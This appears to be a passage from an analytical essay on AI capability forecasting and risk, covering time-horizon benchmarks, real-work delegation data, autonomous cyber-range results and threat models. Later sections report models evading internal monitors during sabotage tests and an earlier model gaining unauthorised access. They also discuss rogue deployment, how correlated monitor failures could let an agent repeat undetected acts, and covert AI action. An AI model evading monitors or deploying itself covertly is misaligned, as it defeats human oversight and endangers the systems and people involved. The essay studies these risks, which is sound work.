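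Selection affects the whole list, because only scored tasks can appear on a chart of progress. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* points out that benchmarks must run quickly and automatically, so they are limited to clean tasks with definite endings. It compares relying on them to searching under a streetlight. Models matched industry experts on one OpenAI benchmark soon after its release, yet the economic effects were muted. The judgements that are hardest to score may also be the slowest to improve, and if so, no benchmark would show it.

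Some of Todd's other examples avoid this problem because they come from the market. About a fifth of the books published in 2026 are more than 25% AI-generated, and these books bring in about 10% of revenue. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in the same year. But these figures depend on price, speed and novelty as well as quality, so they don't measure how good a model's judgement is.

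Todd is right that a low score in one year is weak evidence about the next year's score, and several measurements contradict the claim that only mathematics and code are improving. The estimate of a two-year lag is much less secure, since it depends heavily on extending a few trends. Todd also accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. We can't tell from any of these examples whether improvement came from transfer or direct training, because the models also became larger and were trained on more kinds of work.

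### Training on each valuable task in turn

Developers may not need skills to transfer from mathematics and code, because they can train a model directly on other work. If a model is poor at drafting contracts, they can collect contracts, hire lawyers to write marking guides, and train the model on that task. They can do the same for accounts and medical records. A company pays for this only once, and every copy of the model then has the skill. CLIP's robustness similarly improved through training on a wider range of pictures.

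Results from Yin and colleagues suggest that adding tasks does not necessarily damage existing skills. They replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat requests and scored both with one reward model. The mathematics score was 78.6% instead of 78.8%, while the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.3% to 54.0%. However, they mixed only two kinds of prompt. In a mixture of thousands, some additions might do harm, as some added sketches did with CLIP.

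The cost also limits how far developers can take this. Suppose preparing the training for one task costs $2 million and saves $500 a year for each person who does it. The training pays for itself in a year if 4,000 people do the task, but takes 100 years if only 40 do. Companies will therefore train on common tasks first, and may never train on a procedure used in only one office. Such tasks are individually rare, like the unusual situations that held back driverless cars, but together they could make up a large part of many jobs. Transfer would reduce the cost, because a model that had already learned similar tasks would need less preparation for each new one.

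Todd's point that verifiability is a matter of degree applies here too. Developers can train on a task whose result takes a week to arrive, but they get fewer results for the same time and money. They can also divide a long project into parts they can check sooner, but this helps only if success on the parts leads to success on the whole. For example, a research project can have flawless code and statistics and still address an unimportant question.

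### What a worker learns on the job

Another reply is that no training can prepare a model for everything, because some of what a worker must learn does not exist beforehand. A new employee learns which client dislikes long reports, which figures in the company's records are unreliable, and why last year's attempt failed. The employee also learns from the effects of their own decisions. Some of this information comes only from acting in a market, because customers' preferences are unknown until somebody offers them a product. A simulation can't supply it, because its builder would already have to know those preferences.

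A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so correcting it one day does not change the network they use the next. Developers work around this by giving the model its earlier conversations, a searchable archive or a file of its own notes, which worked well in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Notes may be less effective in a job than in a short game, because a job lasts for months or years and the worker may never find out whether a decision was right. Notes also suit facts and rules the model can state in words. People learn some skills, such as sensing when a negotiation is about to fail, through thousands of small corrections they could not write down. A long enough record might still let a model learn such a skill, but results from short games can't show whether it would.

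AI could also learn from more experience than any human employee could accumulate. A company that runs a model in thousands of workplaces could, where customers allow it, collect the corrections from all of them and train the next version on the result. This would spread knowledge that many workplaces share, but it would not help with facts peculiar to one office.

Todd expects better learning methods to remove much of the remaining difficulty. He argues that finding a more efficient learning algorithm is probably itself a verifiable task, so AI might do it in as little as a year. That is plausible for algorithms whose benefits appear in short tests, since software can measure how many examples a new method needs. It is less plausible for algorithms that learn over months of work, because each full test would take months. Researchers would have to rely on shorter tests and hope that longer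 ones would rank the methods the same way.

A direct test would give AI agents and new employees the same job for six months, with the same access to records and colleagues, and compare how much each group improved between the first month and the last. A second group of agents could start every day without notes, to separate learning from prior skill. If the agents with notes improved as fast as the new employees, the objection about learning on the job would be much weaker, even if the agents had started worse.

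## How long a task AI can finish, in tests and in real research

A six-month job is far longer than anything in the usual tests of AI agents. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how long a job agents can finish, was doubling about every 3.6 months in late 2026. But records from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that agents doing everyday research are reliable only on much shorter tasks than the tests imply. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how reliable an agent has to be and whose working time is used to measure a task's length.

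### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single decisions, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks takes eight hours and requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

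To estimate how long each task takes a skilled person who is new to it, METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the average time of the people who completed it. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and software scored the results.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. Let $t$ be the time a task takes people and $p$ the model's chance of success. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

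$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{T_{50}}{t}\right)^{b}$$

The number $b$ sets how steeply the odds fall. METR chooses the values of $T_{50}$ and $b$ that best match the model's successes and failures. On a task of length $T_{50}$ the odds are even, so $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is

$$T_{80} = \frac{T_{50}}{4^{1/b}}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.86. For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on LessWrong.

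The horizon counts the person's time and not the model's, which may be a few minutes or a whole night.

### Faster doubling and longer tasks

In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In a year, the horizon would grow a little over threefold at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one.

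METR had been running out of hard tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, METR's earlier collection had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. Newsroom America reports that the November update therefore added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

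Measuring how long people take on long tasks is expensive, because it means paying several professionals to spend a week on each one. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The upper limit of its range for the length of task Claude Opus 4.5 can finish was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

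ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the individual horizons were much less certain. If the recorded times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47% because it made the tasks look harder. This omission matters because people failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks in the original study. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

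Progress in ability can also be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose with length among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

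### Why the success rate matters

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model of how success falls with length. Suppose that a task is a long series of steps, that one fatal mistake ruins it, and that the risk of such a mistake is the same in every minute of the task. If that risk is $\lambda$ per hour of human time, the chance of getting through $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Writing $T_{50}$ for the length at which this chance is one half gives

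$$\text{success} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with $T_{50}$ as the half-life. To find the length of task an agent finishes with probability $p$, we solve for $t$:

$$t = T_{50}\,\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. METR fits a different curve, so the last column shows the results from that curve, assuming the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

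| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks requiring a week's work may therefore be dependable only on tasks of half an hour or less. The 99% figures are the least certain, because a test would need hundreds of short tasks to tell a 99% success rate from 97%.

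The constant-failure-rate model overestimates GPT-5's 80% time horizon. It predicts 44 minutes from the 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. One likely reason is that agents fail some short tasks because they lack a particular skill, rather than by chance. On long tasks, agents may do better than this model predicts because they can notice and fix mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizon to this ability.

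Which success rate to use depends on whether a failure does harm, as with a driverless car, or can be discarded, as with a draft of a program. Neither curve determines that choice.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has examined how agents do on the tasks its own researchers give them. Its method appears in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September. An AI classifier looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time that a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A follow-up in November used an updated version of the method, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. These are the percentages of tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

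| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

"Without human intervention" is a strict standard. In the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention from a researcher. Some of these interventions may have been small corrections, and the researcher may still have saved most of a day.

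OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the average success rate even if agents did not improve. Suppose that researchers delegate only monitoring and model-serving code, and that agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for model-serving code. If monitoring grows from 0% to 39% of the delegated tasks, the average success rate rises from 25% to 46%. That increase is nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

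The bias could also run the other way, because people who trust an agent more tend to give it harder work. OpenAI's September post reports that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found a similar change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by estimated time removes part of this effect, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

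Giving everyone the same task rules out changes in what people delegate as the cause of an improvement. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. But this result comes from a single task with a measurable outcome, and it doesn't show how much the newer model would help someone decide what to study.

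OpenAI's staff had mixed opinions of their agents in interviews summarised by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have leading agents for three months. Hypothetical answers may not match what people would actually do, but this one makes sense if a failed attempt takes a researcher a few minutes and a success saves several hours.

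### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such records contradict the time horizons people infer from benchmarks. METR measures some models long after their release and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Naam therefore estimates the time horizon METR would find for a model from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

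At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the ones Naam derives from OpenAI's records of the same models. The ratio for Google is 41, based on the published description of Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also compares both companies' figures with the best model available from any company on 1 September. Its converted horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

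We can check the order of magnitude from OpenAI's published percentages. Treating the two groups of tasks as 3 and 6 hours long and fitting METR's kind of curve through them gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 80% figures are close to Naam's and hardly grew in seven months, which fits Naam's claim that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. But they are extrapolations, because the shortest tasks behind them took two hours. The 50% figures lie within or near the range of the data, and they more than doubled over the same period. They doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The claim that real-world progress is slow therefore depends heavily on using the 80% figures rather than the 50% figures.

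### Objections to the comparison

Critics have questioned the use of ECI. Converting a score into a time horizon magnifies errors, because each fixed increase in the score corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. If four points meant a doubling, for example, a score eight points too high would make the estimated horizon four times too long. The conversion also assumes that the relation between score and horizon in older models holds for newer ones.

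This objection can't explain the whole gap. METR directly measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, already about twice the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply for OpenAI a year later. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the best public models at a little over an hour on METR's older tasks, about five times the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI. Newer models should do even better on those tasks. The direct measurements thus support a gap of at least a factor of five, but not necessarily a factor of 33.

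Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR had a person complete every task in its original collection at least once, to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. Nobody does this for a researcher's requests, which may depend on a broken server, a missing permission or an idea that doesn't work. Let $u$ be the share of tasks that nobody could finish. With a constant failure rate on the rest, success becomes

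$$(1-u)\,2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

For the agent with a 40-hour horizon, the 80% horizon is 13 hours if every task is possible, about 7 hours if 10% of tasks are impossible, and 3.5 hours if 15% are. If 20% are impossible, the 80% horizon is zero for any agent, however capable. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less, which could explain why OpenAI's 80% figure barely moved while its 50% figure more than doubled. OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes, which may have removed some impossible tasks, but probably not all.

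Hidden context, the knowledge that employees pick up on the job, may matter even more, because the request doesn't include it. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect on a small set of METR's own programming tasks. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. When the researchers used the contractors' times as the length of each task, AI performance was consistent with the horizons from the main tests. If they had used the maintainers' times, the same tasks would have counted as far shorter, and the agents would have looked far worse.

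METR's test times come from people without inside knowledge. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would take, a job that OpenAI counts as 20 minutes might take several hours on METR's scale. A difference of this size, together with impossible tasks, could account for a gap of 33. But nobody has published how often insiders and outsiders succeed at OpenAI's or Google's tasks, or how long each group takes. OpenAI could collect this data by giving a random sample of delegated tasks to its own researchers and to outside contractors.

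Naam would regard much of this as support for the argument. Like Epoch AI, Naam thinks that benchmarks favour neat tasks over messy real work. An employer does not care whether an agent failed because it lacked intelligence or because it lacked context, but the reason matters a great deal for forecasts. A company can supply more of the missing context, which could raise success rates without a better model.

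Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Such a lead could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with that company's own records. Naam replies that Anthropic should publish comparable data and calls its secrecy irresponsible.

The little public information about Anthropic concerns how fast its models are improving, not how long a task they can finish. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI assistance could speed up a company's research even if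 its agents were reliable only on short tasks, since a researcher can direct many of them at once.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real work without relying on one company's choice of what to delegate. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the average to about 29 hours.

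The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass. The test is demanding because incomplete work gets no credit, even an architectural plan missing only one drawing.

The best agent in October 2025 passed 2.5% of the projects. Common faults included corrupted files, missing parts and amateurish work. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the best score 13 months earlier, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

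That rise can't continue at the same rate, since no score can exceed 100% and the remaining projects are probably harder. Some of it may come from agents learning to use design and video software, which few could operate in 2025, rather than from better work in general. But the mix of tasks didn't change, so it can't have inflated the trend, and many of the projects have no answer that software could check. The rise is therefore some of the best evidence that progress has extended beyond mathematics and code.

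The index leaves out important parts of a job. A freelance brief is meant to be complete, so agents need little inside knowledge of a company. The index also excludes projects that involve talking with a client or working in a team. If a client rejected nearly three in five results, somebody would have to check them all, which would reduce the saving.

### How large the gap is, and how fast scores rise

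The gap between tests and real work is one finding, and the speed at which real-work scores rise is another. Naam is right that a time horizon from a benchmark should not be read as the length of job an employer can safely hand over. It doesn't follow that agents will take decades to manage such jobs. If real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor $k$, and both horizons double every $d$ months, then the delay is

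$$d\,\log_2 k$$

A factor of 33 amounts to a delay of only about 18 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 25 months if it is five months.

The crucial assumption is that the factor stays constant. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on neater ones of the same length, but improved on both at similar rates. Even the messier tasks were neat compared with most jobs, so the result may not extend to real workplaces.

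Forecasts from OpenAI's records depend on the success rate required. If the rough horizons in the table above kept growing at the same pace, agents would reach 50% success on eight-hour tasks in about nine months, but 80% would take more than seven years. Two months of data can't support a forecast that far ahead, and a change in what researchers delegate could alter both figures. The difference still matters for predicting danger or disruption. The faster trend is the relevant one where someone can check an agent's work and discard the failures, but the slower trend applies where each failure does lasting damage, unless much of the slowness reflects missing context that companies could supply.

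## What a serious threat requires of an AI system

How reliable an agent has to be depends on the consequences of its failures, in harmful work as well as useful work. The second premise of the argument from brittleness is that a serious threat requires competence on many unfamiliar tasks. This is mostly false for cyberattack, which governments and companies tested heavily in 2026, because attackers can use familiar weaknesses and try again when something fails. The premise is closer to true for biological weapons, which take laboratory work, and for an AI system that would have to act unnoticed for months.

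### Twenty attempts and twenty steps

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts at some attack, that the attempts are independent, and that failures cost the attacker nothing. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Now suppose that a plan has 20 steps, that another agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and that one mistake ruins the plan. The chance of completing it is

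$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The agent that usually fails is therefore the more dangerous of the two. But if the second agent could retry each failed step once, it would succeed at 99% of the steps and complete the plan 82% of the time, so a long plan is fragile only when mistakes are hard to notice or undo.

Attempts by a brittle system are not independent, however. If it misreads some feature of a target, it will probably misread it again on the next attempt. Let $p$ be the chance of success per attempt, which varies from one target to another. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts, averaged over targets, is

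$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big]$$

If $p$ is 0.1 for every target, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 88% of the time. If $p$ is 0.5 for a fifth of the targets and zero for the rest, a single attempt still succeeds 10% of the time on average, but 20 attempts succeed against only a fifth of the targets.

An attacker can make up for a low chance of success by trying many organisations, unless they need to get into one particular network. With a 3% chance of getting into each of 100 organisations whose weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of getting into at least one is about 95%.

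### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

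These averages show how strongly a long attack depends on reliability at each step. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and an attempt ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then corresponds to a 95.3% success rate per step, and an average of 22 to 97.6%. The chance of completing all 32 steps is 22% for the weaker model and 46% for the stronger one, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the chance of a complete attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is fewer than this estimate predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These figures are rough because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one.

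Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos later solved the range in three of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, and it followed many recommended security practices. The table shows the results AISI published on 1 December, with times and costs from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

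| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the AI Security Institute (AISI), said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. This is evidence against the view that AI systems can only repeat attacks from their training data. AISI also points out in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models found routes nobody had intentionally placed in the range.

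The results also fit the point about correlated attempts, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. More tries would probably not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol much. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row make it unlikely that its true success rate on this network is below about 78%, but it might fail just as consistently on another network with different defences.

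### What the simulation left out

The test conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

Because the safeguards were off, the test measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. That difference matters less for attackers who use other models without such safeguards, although those models may be weaker than Astra. The extra access probably made the start of the attack easier, so the results are weaker evidence that the models could have broken in from outside.

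The missing defenders probably matter most, because people who respond to alarms can stop an attacker from retrying without consequences. In *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026), Starks describes two exercises in which staff of the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked real organisations with their permission. The staff gained initial access to both, but a water facility soon noticed them and shut them out, while a government organisation received security alerts and failed to act on them. An AI attacker that does not try to avoid alarms might therefore fail against the water facility and succeed against the government organisation.

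OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra still has trouble with unfamiliar software. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known security flaws, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. This drop looks like brittleness, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. An attacker who can choose among many flaws can still do a great deal of damage with a tool that works on 39% of them.

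*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws and posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on tests of evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%. Skill at breaking in may therefore be improving faster than skill at staying hidden.

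OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical", one level above the "High" it gave earlier models. The rating applies to models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with the rating. Irregular's findings make GPT-6 Astra's real-world capabilities less certain, but those findings predate the Zero Energy test.

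### Real attacks use old weaknesses

People who attack companies rarely need an AI system anywhere near the "Critical" level. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software written to test an organisation's security, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These AI agents were faster and cheaper than people working by hand, and searched more thoroughly. They can find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

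This is direct evidence against the second premise. The agents repeat familiar operations against many organisations, some of which have left familiar weaknesses open. A person chooses the targets and can take over when an agent gets stuck. Unfamiliar conditions protect an organisation only if it differs from the others, for instance because it has fixed the familiar weaknesses. The NCSC thinks good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

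The rise in attacks is recent. When Martin (2026) wrote *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* in September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC describes the agents as noisy, so some of the later increase may reflect how easy these attacks are to recognise. Noisiness is a real weakness, though the agency warns that future tools may be quieter.

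Official assessments of the danger went out of date quickly in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts published in February, noted that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted by TechInformed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cyber test in January, but that Anthropic did not discover this until August. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. Martin notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

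### How much robustness other threats require

Other threats differ from cyberattack in who can correct the system's mistakes and in the consequences of a failed attempt. The table compares four of them.

| Threat | Who corrects mistakes | Cost of a failed attempt | Protection from unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that people direct | The attacker | Usually low, but higher if defenders respond | Little |
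| Automated AI research | Researchers and software tests | Time and computing | Some, by slowing the work |
| Biological misuse | The person in the laboratory, if skilled enough | Weeks, materials and possible discovery | Probably substantial, but hard to measure |
| An AI system acting covertly for months | Nobody | Discovery, which may end the attempt | The most, for now |

**Automated AI research** worries safety researchers because AI systems that speed up their own development could make every other danger arrive sooner. It needs some competence on unfamiliar tasks, since research means trying new things. But a company can discard failed experiments, and people can do the parts that agents do badly. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

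$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times as fast. Brittleness in the remaining fifth therefore prevents an explosive acceleration but still allows a very large one. The success rates in OpenAI's research records rule out full automation but not a useful speedup.

METR (2026) raised this point in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR replied that this argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. Later that year, METR used extensive access to private data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that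 much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it.

**Biological misuse** is harder to do by trial and error than a cyberattack. An attacker can tell at once whether a cyberattack has worked, but a laboratory procedure can take days or weeks, use up materials and fail for reasons a beginner does not recognise. The AI system has only the person's reports to work from. If its advice contains a mistake, a trained biologist may notice it, but a novice may not. Brittleness therefore gives more protection against novices than against people who already have relevant skills. Materials would still be difficult to get even if the system never made a mistake.

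*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's experts also thought that material obstacles might still hold people back, but found it hard to judge how much. By October there was somewhat more reason for concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model improves people's performance. His statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adds that Anthropic had blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Such attempts are evidence of intent, but asking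 a model for help is far from building a working weapon, so they do not show how well practical obstacles hold people back.

**An AI system acting covertly** for a long time would need the most robustness. No person would be correcting its mistakes, because the people around it would be trying to stop it. Even a 1% chance of discovery each day leaves only a 2.6% chance of getting through a year:

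$$0.99^{365} \approx 0.026$$

Limited feedback and unforeseen changes are greater obstacles than the length of a task alone. METR (2026) describes agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take a person weeks. Such an agent can test its program and fix errors. An agent evading a monitor usually cannot find out whether the monitor has detected it until someone intervenes. It also has to deal with changes it could not have prepared for, such as a new security rule or an unexpected question from a colleague.

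METR assessed this danger in early 2026 with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers "rogue deployment", in which agents inside a company run without its knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of the time could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it very robust, according to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). Monitors caught more than 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. If each act had the same, independent chance of escaping detection, three in a row would all go undetected less than 1% of the time.

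But a monitor's failures are correlated too, so an agent that happened on a kind of act the monitor never flags could repeat it indefinitely, much as the adversary repeatedly beat KataGo with the same ring. There are signs that detection is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that the model broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. This is compatible with the earlier results, which concern what the model can do on request rather than what it does by default.

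### A verdict of low risk that depends on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered this danger as it stood in mid-July. Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and security would probably limit the harm from less severe kinds.

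*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents METR's assessment, published in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

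The reason for a low rating determines how long it stays valid. Let $c$ be the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe unnoticed, $a$ the chance that it would try if it could, and $f$ the chance that safeguards would then fail. The risk is

$$c \times a \times f$$

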